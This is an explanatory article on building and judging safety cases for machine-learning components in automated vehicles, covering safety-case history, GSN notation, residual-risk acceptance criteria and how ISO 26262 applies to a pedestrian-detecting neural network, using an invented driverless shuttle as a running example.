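# Safety Cases for Machine-Learning Systems: Building and Judging Arguments under ISO 26262, UL 4600 and Related Standards

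## What a safety case is and what machine learning changes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or operates the system writes the case, and in many industries a regulator reviews it before the system goes into service. Nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil platforms and air traffic control all have safety cases. The wider term "assurance case" covers arguments of the same form about any property, such as security. Developers of automated vehicles also write safety cases, but part of the vehicle is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data instead of from a program written by an engineer. The older industries mostly did not face this difficulty.

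The running example is an invented driverless shuttle on a fixed urban route. A neural network processes the shuttle's camera images at 10 frames a second to detect pedestrians. About once every 10 operating hours, or 360,000 frames, the shuttle must brake for a pedestrian. The frames on which somebody's safety depends are therefore a tiny share of the total, and the network can perform well on average and still perform poorly on them.

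A hazard is a potential source of harm. The obvious hazard for the shuttle is that it keeps moving towards a pedestrian in its path. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so failing to detect a pedestrian carries less risk when the shuttle is moving at walking pace than at full speed. The developer can reduce the risk with a lower speed limit, a second type of sensor or better training data. The risk that remains after all such measures is the residual risk. It never reaches zero for a vehicle that moves among people, so the safety case has to argue that it is acceptable.

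*Safety cases*, the guide that the United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, defines the remaining terms well. A claim is an assertion that its author can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for example that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity in normal operation. Evidence is the body of facts behind the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the shuttle's developer claims that the brakes stop it within a specified distance, and offers a test report as evidence. In the argument, the developer has to explain why tests on a dry track with new brake pads support a claim about a wet street and worn pads.

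### From nuclear plants to offshore platforms

The British nuclear industry had safety cases long before most other industries. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the legal duty to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which requires plants to have a licence. A standard condition of that licence is an adequate safety case. Chemical plants followed after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974 and a chemical disaster struck Seveso in Italy two years later. By 1984, British regulations required manufacturers to write a safety report with their own assessment of what could go wrong on their sites.

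The offshore industry adopted safety cases late, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the first of its 106 recommendations was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). The government made the regulations in 1992. After 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to operate an installation whose safety case the regulator had not accepted (Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995). Stroud, in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026), dates the original concept to Cullen's report, but in Wilkinson's chronology, Cullen spread an existing idea.

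The offshore reform changed the kind of rule operators had to follow. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the old regime as one set of rigid regulations for every installation, enforced by inspectors. Under the new regime, operators had to identify the hazards on their own platforms and demonstrate that they could run the platforms safely. Wilkinson illustrates the contrast with two older British laws. Under regulations of 1965, nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device, a requirement that an inspector can simply check. The Factories Act 1961 instead set a goal: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced." The employer has to work out which parts are dangerous and what sort of fence is enough, and then defend those decisions. A safety case is a long written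 answer to a goal-based rule of this kind.

Checklists have their merits. Wilkinson reports that many people credited the power press rules and active inspectors with a dramatic fall in accidents, though he doubts that anyone researched the causes in detail. Companies under a goal-based regime still answer to a regulator. Once the offshore regulator accepts a safety case, the operator commits an offence if it runs the platform in a way that departs from the case.

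Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it. While writing the case for a platform from the 1970s, one operator found long stretches of pressure relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. Of the 21 companies surveyed in HSE's evaluation, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, but ten of the other twelve gave the main credit to the Cullen report, so the effect of the safety case is hard to separate from that of the inquiry. The benefit can also fade. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announces new guidance meant to turn safety cases back into documents that operators use to run a plant, rather than paperwork for the regulator.

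### Reading an argument in GSN

A safety case for a real system can run to many documents, and the structure of a long argument is hard to see in prose, so many authors draw the argument as a diagram. The most common diagram language is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A small argument for the shuttle needs seven elements.

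| Element | Shape | Text | Place in the diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path | Top |
| Context C1 | Rectangle with rounded ends | Description of the fixed urban route and its operating conditions | Beside G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument over detection and braking | Below G1 |
| Assumption A1 | Oval with the letter A | Every detection reaches the brake controller | Beside S1 |
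| Goal G2 | Rectangle | The camera network detects pedestrians who are in view | Below S1 |
| Goal G3 | Rectangle | The brakes stop the shuttle within the specified distance after a detection | Below S1 |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Brake test report | Below G3 |

Goals are claims, and solutions are references to evidence. Lines with solid arrowheads run down from each claim to whatever supports it: from G1 through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from G3 to the test report. Lines with hollow arrowheads run sideways to the context and the assumption. A goal must be a full sentence that can be true or false, so "brake testing" cannot be a goal. A solution is a noun phrase because it refers to evidence, such as a test report, and does not state a claim. Context applies to everything below the point where it is attached, so the brake tests behind G3 have to suit the hills and surfaces of the route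 in C1.

G2 and G3 are not enough to establish G1, although the author asserts that they are by drawing them under it. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at less than the stopping distance, the shuttle hits her even though the network detects her and the brakes perform as specified. In the vocabulary of the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which Stroud reproduces, the argument is invalid because its premises can all be true while its conclusion is false. The author could repair it by adding a third sub-goal about slowing down beside parked vehicles. A detection that gets lost on its way to the brake controller would instead make A1 false, and an argument with a false premise is unsound even if its reasoning is valid. SCSC defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, so a careful reader checks the assumptions, which are drawn as ovals, early.

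GSN makes such faults easier to find, but the diagram only records what its author asserts, and SCSC leaves readers to judge whether the support is adequate. In the shuttle's diagram, G2 has nothing beneath it, so a small hollow diamond on its lower edge would mark it as undeveloped. Most of the work of a safety case for machine learning is developing the argument and evidence needed to support G2.

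The other common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the British consultancy Adelard developed. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, describes the approach behind it in terms close to GSN's, with claims about the system supported by arguments and evidence. Stroud lists five standard building blocks for the argument steps: splitting a claim into parts, making a vague term precise, replacing a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, calculating or proving a value, and connecting a claim directly to evidence. In CAE, Strategy S1 would be a split into parts, and the step from G3 to the brake test report would be a direct connection to evidence.

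### The chain behind conventional software

For conventional software, the author of a safety case has an established way to get from hazard to evidence. For a door interlock on the same shuttle, the hazard is that the shuttle moves off while a passenger stands in an open doorway. Engineers derive the safety requirement that the shuttle must not move while a door is open. The specification makes this exact, for instance by requiring the motor controller to set the drive torque to zero whenever either of two door switches reads "open". The design assigns this function to one small module, a programmer writes the code, and a tester tries all four combinations of switch readings. Anyone can trace the chain from the hazard down to a line of code, or from a failed test back up to the hazard.

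Most software has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so engineers rely more on other checks. Reviewers compare the code with the specification, software tools search the code for errors such as division by zero, and testers try a few values from each range of inputs that the specification treats alike. These methods depend on a complete specification and code that a person can read.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

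Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the established methods do not carry over to learned components, because a representative data set typically replaces a detailed specification. The chain for the camera network starts with a hazard and a safety requirement much like those of the interlock, but the specification is harder to write. Engineers can specify from what distance the network must detect a pedestrian, and with how much of the body hidden. They cannot write a complete list of what a pedestrian looks like and turn it into rules, which is largely why the shuttle needs a neural network. The list would have to include a child, a wheelchair user, a worker kneeling at a manhole and somebody carrying a mattress, and exclude a life-size poster and a reflection in a shop window.

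In place of the list there is a training set of *n* pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), in which each *x* is an image and each *y* is the correct answer for it, usually a label that a person attached by hand. Supervised learning, the method behind most such detectors, treats the labels as the outputs of an unknown function *f* and looks for a function *h* that approximates *f*. It does so by adjusting the parameters of *h* until a measure of error, the loss, is small. A common choice is the average over the training set:

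(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *L* is the error on a single image. The average matters for safety because if one training image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user, missing every wheelchair user typically raises the average error only slightly. A gap in the data or a wrong label therefore acts like a mistake in a specification, except that no document contains a sentence a reviewer could find and correct.

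Reading the code reveals little about what the network will detect, because the program that runs it mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian". The shuttle still needs code review to catch crashes and memory errors, but code review cannot show that the network will detect the kneeling worker.

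That makes the safety case rely more on testing, which is also weaker for machine learning. A single high-definition colour frame holds more than 6 million values, and Paterson and colleagues point out that nobody can supply a complete set of inputs for a camera system in the open world. Ordinary code can also have too many possible inputs to test, but testers can use one value to represent a range of similar ones. They cannot do this with a neural network, because a slight change in brightness, or in a few pixels, can turn a detection into a miss. A pass on one frame therefore does not guarantee a pass on the almost identical frame a tenth of a second later.

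Even a trustworthy error rate is not enough to establish safety, because the harm a wrong output does depends on the speed, the traffic and what the rest of the vehicle does with it. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that recognises a road sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place. The sign applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway, but the car stops abruptly on the main carriageway.

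A claim that was true at release can also become false later without anyone modifying the shuttle. The interlock's specification stays correct as long as the doors and switches stay the same, but the training data show the streets as they were when filmed. If a new kind of scooter becomes popular, a building site pushes people off the pavement, or a camera lens clouds over, the camera images become less like the training data, but the network stays the same.

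All this makes a goal-based safety case more suitable than a checklist for a learned component, but it also makes the case hard to write. A rule like the one for power presses draws on long experience with one type of machine. Machine learning has no comparable set of established safety practices, and Paterson and colleagues conclude that developers must be able to explain to a range of stakeholders how they have achieved sufficient safety. Under G2, the shuttle's developer has to build that explanation from records of the data, statistical test results, analyses of known weaknesses and limits on the harm that can result if the system misses a pedestrian. Reviewers also have little such experience, so they have less to judge the explanation against than they would for an interlock.

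Four documents cover most of this subject for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable on the shuttle. ISO 21448 covers performance insufficiencies, which are design limits that cause unsafe behaviour even though nothing has broken, as when the network misses a pedestrian against low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data used to train a learned component. UL 4600, which dates from 2020, covers the safety case for the complete vehicle and applies to products that operate without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it prescribes no particular technology and presents its guidance as a structured set of claims,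 argument and evidence.

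## Setting the criterion for acceptable residual risk

Goal G2 in the shuttle's argument states that the camera network detects pedestrians who are in view. Any detector eventually misses someone, so the developer has to say how often the network may fail and why that figure is low enough. The acceptance criterion is the stated condition under which residual risk counts as acceptable. Tests and analyses further down the safety case can show that the shuttle meets the criterion, but not that the developer chose a good one.

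*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the order of work under ISO 21448. The developer first picks a rationale for accepting risk and a matching benchmark, such as the accident rate of comparable vehicles. It then derives the criterion from the benchmark, and only after that chooses test methods and pass marks. A developer that starts from the tests it can afford will probably set a criterion that those tests can show has been met.

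### The candidate criteria

Under the criterion "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the developer keeps adding safety measures until the next one would cost too much for the risk it removes. What is practicable changes with technology, so a shuttle that satisfies ALARP today may fail it once a better sensor becomes cheap. ALARP applies only to risks below an upper limit; a risk above that limit is intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce. Without the limit, a developer could release a network that misreads one stop sign in 200 on the grounds that nobody can build a better network.

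GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as the comparable system already in use. This suits a new train on an old line, but a driverless shuttle has no technical predecessor, and its nearest equivalent is a bus with a human driver. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) instead starts from the death rate that people already face and allows a new system to add only an insignificant amount to it. The resulting targets are very strict, and a learned component may be unable to meet them.

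For automated driving, *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports growing attention to a positive risk balance, meaning that automated vehicles cause less harm than human drivers would. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces much of the idea to an ethics commission of the German transport ministry. In 2017 the commission held that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If the systems achieve that, the commission considers technically unavoidable residual risks acceptable.

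According to Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, ALARP is the primary criterion in the United Kingdom, while regulators in the United States and the European Union mostly use "absence of unreasonable risk", which sets no numerical limit. American regulators weigh how useful the product is, how many people it exposes, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a safer design was feasible. In May 2026 the engineering society SAE International proposed a clarification for the United Nations guidance on automated driving systems. Under SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a performance issue counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that the risk is unreasonable within the declared operational design domain, but someone must still decide how much risk is unreasonable.

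Regulators often fill the gap with a comparison to human drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) identifies human driving as the baseline in two regulations based on the absence of unreasonable risk, UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. The EU regulation leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, who must take into account, where available, accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre points out in its guidance that this figure does not reflect how careful drivers perform. The European Transport Safety Council objects to leaving the criteria to manufacturers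 and wants authorities to set the acceptable level of safety.

### What "safer than a human driver" leaves open

The average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who drive drunk, speed or look at their phones. A vehicle that only matches it is statistically safer than a drunk driver but less safe than a sober one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions the alternatives of comparing the vehicle only with unimpaired drivers or aiming for no at-fault losses.

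Great Britain uses a different reference driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a standard equal to such drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. According to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), the consultation was open until 9 September.

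The British law commissions consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Every respondent wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on the rest. Some respondents to the government's later call for evidence thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it, and that insisting on one would delay vehicles it expects to prevent casualties.

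The draft has ten principles, most of them about behaviour such as anticipating hazards, and no numerical target. The government says early deployments will be too small to test a target statistically, local collision data are unreliable in places, and collisions come to light only after ministers have authorised the vehicle. It relies instead on the belief that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will make the roads safer. That inference is weaker for a learned component than for a person. An examiner can assume that somebody who notices pedestrians throughout a driving test will notice one in a wheelchair next week, but a network that detects pedestrians throughout its tests may still miss the one in a wheelchair. A safety case under this standard therefore needs its own evidence that good behaviour in the tests means little harm on the road.

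Differences in roads and cars can affect a safety comparison as much as differences in driving. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. An automated vehicle that stays on the safest roads could therefore appear far safer than human drivers elsewhere without driving any better. The draft British principles address this by requiring comparison data from similar places and circumstances, and from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

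New equipment can distort the result too. Suppose every automated car has automatic emergency braking and most of the older cars in the baseline lack it. The braking might account for the whole improvement, even if the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, although their cars were reportedly still much safer than the American fleet as a whole.

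The developer also has to choose which harm to count. Deaths matter most, but they occur only about once in 74 million miles of driving in the United States and once in 192 million in the United Kingdom, so they are of little use for judging a small new fleet. Injuries and minor collisions are more frequent, so the developer can measure their rates sooner. However, a fleet can have fewer of these and still have a cluster of severe crashes, for example after a faulty software update reaches every vehicle at once.

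Finally, the criterion must state how much safer than a human driver the vehicle has to be. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation popularised the view that 10% better is enough to justify deployment. Liu and colleagues found that the public might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. The difference in risk between Pennsylvania's road types is at least as large as the four- to fivefold margin, so a careless choice of baseline could cancel that margin entirely.

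### Whether a better average is enough

The argument for positive risk balance is that deploying automated vehicles once they are safer than human drivers would save lives. If automated vehicles killed 10% fewer people than human drivers do, waiting until they were nearly perfect would lead to more deaths each year than deploying them, even counting the deaths caused by their flaws.

The objection begins with how developers calculate the total. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the usual method, which multiplies three quantities for each scenario and combines the results across the operational design domain. In simplified form:

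*R* = Σ *E*ₛ × *P*ₛ × *C*ₛ

Here *E*ₛ is how often scenario *s* occurs, *P*ₛ is the probability of a crash in it, and *C*ₛ is the severity of the consequences. The sum can fall while some of its terms rise. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but everyone it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote a less extreme case from Goodall, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, for a net saving of 900 lives.

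Negligence is a separate complaint because it can arise even if no group is worse off. A court judges a driver's conduct in the incident itself, so someone who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty if they run a red light and kill a pedestrian. Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the same standard and make its manufacturer responsible.

Regulators already act on recurring defects regardless of a vehicle's overall safety record. In the United States, for example, recalls usually concern one dangerous feature. Koopman (2024) cites a Tesla recall linked to 956 crashes and 29 deaths, and proposes defining risk to include patterns of losses as well as individual losses.

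Defenders of an average-risk criterion can reply that constraints also lead to deaths. Keeping Goodall's hypothetical vehicles off the road would save 100 pedestrians but result in the deaths of 1,000 car occupants, which would look like ordinary accidents. Human driving does not distribute risk fairly either. Koopman and Widen accept that limiting risk transfer arguably reduces the possible safety benefit.

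The reply is much weaker when a defect is easy to fix. A developer whose vehicles roll through stop signs can correct that and still save as many lives. The reply is also weak early in a deployment, when the number of lives saved is a forecast based on limited mileage but the pattern of crashes is already on record. It is strongest when the trade-off is real and years of driving have established the numbers. The remaining disagreement is then about whether it is ethical to expose one group to more danger for the larger benefit of another, which more testing will not settle.

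Both sides want to keep average risk as a criterion. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls avoiding a net increase in harm "table stakes", and Koopman and Widen treat positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient. They would also require no net transfer of risk to vulnerable groups, almost no negligent driving, conformance with industry safety standards, and a check of each behaviour against ALARP or unreasonable risk. Finally, they want developers to address ethical concerns, such as companies shifting blame for crashes onto their test drivers.

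Under the 2022 European Union rules, the manufacturer must show that its system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) builds a safety argument on the same distinction between global and scenario-based criteria. The draft British principles are looser because they rule out "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which could permit a modest increase. By contrast, a 2020 European Commission ethics report held that no category of road user should face more harm.

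Such constraints depend on how finely the developer divides the scenarios and groups. Almost any vehicle will be worse than a human driver in at least one division if the divisions are narrow enough, while very broad divisions make the constraint add little beyond the average. The developer should therefore choose the divisions before seeing the results.

### Two criteria for a learned component

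A developer can apply several criteria at once. In *Risk Management Core* (2023), the developer assigns each risk to the criteria that apply to it and further reduces any risk that violates them. One proposal for AI components combines a fixed numerical target and ALARP, which make up for each other's weaknesses.

ALARP is included because machine learning changes quickly. A fixed list of safety measures would soon be out of date, whereas ALARP requires the developer to adopt better measures as they become practicable. But a component may still be too dangerous after the developer's best effort, as with the network that misreads one stop sign in 200, so it must also meet the target. GAMAB is a poor source for the target because many AI functions have no technical predecessor. MEM can supply a target, but a positive risk balance may give one that is easier to achieve.

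The proposal's example is an industrial mobile robot that must recognise when a person gives way to it. The target is that the robot wrongly detects such a signal in at most one of *N* cases. Because a test covers only a sample of situations, the developer also sets a confidence level, for instance by allowing at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the robot passes the test without meeting the target.

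The two criteria need different evidence. Independent test results support the claim that the target has been met. For ALARP, the developer records what it did to improve the model and why it stopped, for example because further searches for better training settings no longer brought reasonable gains. But a reviewer can't be sure that the developer has done everything practicable, because engineers know too little about which measures work best. There is also little operating experience to check the targets against.

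### A budget for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's developer sets a budget of 10⁻⁷ pedestrian collisions per operating hour from missed detections, or one in 10 million hours. The budget is illustrative, and a real developer would have to derive it from a benchmark and defend it. Critical encounters, in which the shuttle must brake for a pedestrian, happen about 0.1 times per operating hour. If every failure to detect the pedestrian in time leads to a collision, the highest acceptable failure rate is:

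10⁻⁷ collisions per hour ÷ 0.1 encounters per hour = 10⁻⁶ failures per encounter

The developer can now rewrite G2 as a claim that evidence could support: in at most one in a million critical encounters on the route, the camera network fails to detect the pedestrian in time. This 10⁻⁶ rate is per encounter and is not comparable to an error rate per image, because a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects her a tenth of a second later usually leaves the shuttle time to brake.

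The result moves in proportion to the budget and in inverse proportion to the number of encounters:

| Budget (collisions per hour) | Critical encounters per hour | Highest acceptable failure rate per encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| **10⁻⁷ (running example)** | **0.1** | **10⁻⁶** |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10⁻⁷ |

The last row describes a busier route, where the same network would have to be ten times as reliable to meet the same budget. A stricter figure also takes more test evidence to support.

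The shuttle's budget resembles the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷, but it covers only collisions with pedestrians from one cause, whereas the EU figure covers deaths from all causes. If one such collision in ten were fatal, which is another invented figure, the budget would allow 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the EU figure. The rest would be left for brake faults, collisions with cyclists and all other hazards.

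The budget is still an average, so it has the weakness that Koopman and Widen describe. If one critical encounter in 100 involves a wheelchair user, and the network misses one wheelchair user in 10,000 but nobody else, the overall failure rate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. That is exactly on target, but a wheelchair user faces 100 times the average risk in each encounter. Under ALARP, the developer would have to add training images of wheelchair users if that reduced the misses at reasonable cost. The developer could also apply the limit of 10⁻⁶ to each group separately. However, the shuttle would meet a wheelchair user in a critical encounter only about once in 1,000 operating hours, so collecting evidence on the road for that group would take 100 times as long as for the average.

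## Applying ISO 26262 to a learned component

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and mistakes that a network makes without malfunctioning fall under ISO 21448. ISO 26262 still matters for the shuttle's camera network because a trained network is software, and the standard's rules for software development apply to any software whose failure could violate a safety requirement.

### From the item to the ASIL

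The work starts with the item definition, which describes the system, its functions, its boundaries and the conditions in which it operates. For the shuttle, the item could be the system that stops the vehicle for pedestrians, including the cameras, the computer that runs the network, the brake controller and the brakes. If the developer leaves the cameras' power supply outside the boundary, the later analysis may overlook a power failure.

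In the hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers work out how the item could malfunction and what would follow in each driving situation. For example, if a fault stops the detector's output, the brake controller receives no detections and the shuttle drives on as if the street were empty. For each hazard, the engineers write a top-level safety requirement, called a safety goal. Here the goal is that the shuttle must not keep moving towards a pedestrian in its path.

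The engineers then rate the hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and a higher class means the people involved, especially the driver, are less likely to react in time to avoid the harm. A table in Part 3 of the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. If the ratings are at least S1, E1 and C1, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough.

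| Situation when the detector goes silent | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No driver, pedestrians near the path on almost every trip | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| No driver, pedestrians near the path less often | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |
| A driver on board who can usually brake in time, pedestrians near the path on almost every trip | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |

The exposure rating depends on how the developer words the situation. "Pedestrians walk close to the route" is true of almost every trip and gives E4. "A pedestrian steps out and the shuttle has to brake" happens about once in 10 operating hours, so a developer could argue for E3 and avoid the stricter requirements of ASIL D, although the street is the same. A reviewer should read the description of the situation before accepting the lower rating. The shuttle's developer chooses E4 and works to ASIL D.

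### Controllability without a driver

The shuttle has no driver, and the developer can't count on a pedestrian jumping clear, so C3 is the only defensible controllability rating. The same holds for most of the shuttle's other hazards, so the rating provides little information. It doesn't distinguish a shuttle that detects the silence and stops from one that keeps driving.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose to fill the gap with two measurements. Transferability, from T0 (best) to T3, rates how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a fallback that brings it to a safe state in time. The deadline is the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the moment when it can cause a hazardous event. Predictability, from P0 (best) to P3, rates how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will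 do. The two combine into a single class:

*C*ᵤ = min(3, *T* + Δ)

Here *T* is the number of the transferability class, and Δ is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. If the shuttle responds to a silent detector with a controlled stop in its lane, it would probably rate T2. With P1 for predictability, *C*ᵤ is 2.

Entering that 2 in place of C3 would lower the shuttle from ASIL D to ASIL C. Shinde and colleagues rule this out because it would count the same fallback twice. The emergency stop is how the shuttle meets its safety goal, so it can't also be a reason to treat the goal as less demanding. They want *C*ᵤ reported next to the normal rating as supplementary evidence, though the paper, somewhat inconsistently, also has *C*ᵤ inform the controllability rating. The formula is only an illustration. Shinde and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that takes the worse of the two classes,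 and say that any standard version would have to be calibrated against data on hazardous events.

The proposal is more practical where it compares the fallback specified in the design with the one that tests support. Suppose the design has the shuttle pull over to the kerb, which would rate T1, but parked vans block the kerb on part of the route, so the shuttle has to stop in the lane. The evidence then falls one class short of the design's rating, and the developer must qualify the claim, test further or remove that part of the route from the operational design domain.

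### What the hardware target covers

For ASIL D, random hardware failures that violate the safety goal, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out memory chip, must occur at a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or once in 100 million hours. Engineers can't predict when a particular part will fail, but they can estimate the rate from data on many similar parts.

The figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour does not apply to the network's errors. A network does not wear out, and if it misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss her whenever it processes exactly the same image with the same parameters. ISO 26262 treats faults of this kind as systematic and sets no permitted rate for them. Dividing 10⁻⁸ per hour by 0.1 critical encounters per hour gives one missed pedestrian in 10 million encounters, and dividing it by 36,000 frames per hour gives about 3 × 10⁻¹³ errors per frame, but the standard neither contains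 these limits nor implies them. The shuttle's limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per encounter comes from the developer's own collision budget, and it would be the same if the hazard had been rated ASIL C.

For software, ISO 26262 requires rigorous development instead of setting a target failure rate. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) summarise the principle as an assumption that the residual risk from software failure will be acceptable if the developer works rigorously enough. The ASIL determines how much rigour is enough. The assumption is reasonable for conventional programs because engineers have long experience of which practices prevent bugs, but they have much less experience of which ones keep a neural network from missing pedestrians.

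The principle also leads to a strict reading of test results. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a very low failure rate is acceptable for hardware because nobody can eliminate random failures. But programmers can eliminate every software error on an input they know about, so each failed test is serious at every ASIL. If the shuttle's network detects 99.9% of the 100,000 pedestrians in a test set, the developer has 100 failures to assess one by one. The developer can't simply patch them, because retraining the network may fix some and cause new ones.

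### From the safety goal to the safety case

Engineers refine the safety goal first into functional requirements, then into technical ones, and finally into requirements for particular hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL, although the standard lets developers split an ASIL across redundant channels under certain conditions.

This works well for the silent detector. The functional requirement is that the shuttle brakes when it loses detection. An empty street also produces no detections, so the technical requirements are that the network sends a message for every frame, even if the message is "no pedestrian", and that a monitor brakes the shuttle if three messages in a row fail to arrive, which takes 0.3 seconds at 10 frames a second. A programmer can write this monitor from a complete specification, like the door interlock.

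Software development then follows the V-model. On the left side of the V, engineers work from safety requirements to the software architecture and then to individual units of code, verifying each result against the previous step. On the right side, they test the units, then the integrated software, then the complete software against its safety requirements. Part 6 lists methods for each step and states how strongly it recommends them at each ASIL. For example, it highly recommends graceful degradation for error handling at ASIL C and D, but independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D.

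The standard also requires a safety case. As Salay and Czarnecki describe it, the case lists the hazards and safety goals, traces each goal through the requirements to the software, and presents the results of verification and testing. It must also include an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. Much of the case is meant to show that the developer followed the process with adequate rigour. That argument works well for the monitor. But the network has no complete specification or readable code, and it must meet the requirement to detect the pedestrian, which comes from the same safety goal and is also ASIL D.

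### Which software methods still work

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, were among the first to check the standard's software methods systematically against machine learning. They found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for single software units did not apply to machine learning at all. A year later, Salay and Czarnecki extended the work to every software requirement in Part 6 of the 2011 edition. They assumed that machine learning is used only in single components within a conventional architecture. In 2017, they and Queiroz had recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because such a system has no stable components to analyse.

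The 2018 report counts 83 methods in Part 6. Of these, 31 concern architecture design and verification, integration, and testing of the complete software, whose non-learned parts are still conventional code. The report's verdicts on the other 52 fall into rough groups. One group, "need adapting", includes methods that work only as far as someone can specify the network's behaviour.

| Methods | Number | Carry over | Need adapting | Do not apply |
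| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding guidelines | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Error detection in the architecture | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Error handling in the architecture | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Notations for unit design | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Principles of unit design and coding | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Verification of units | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Unit testing | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Deriving test cases | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
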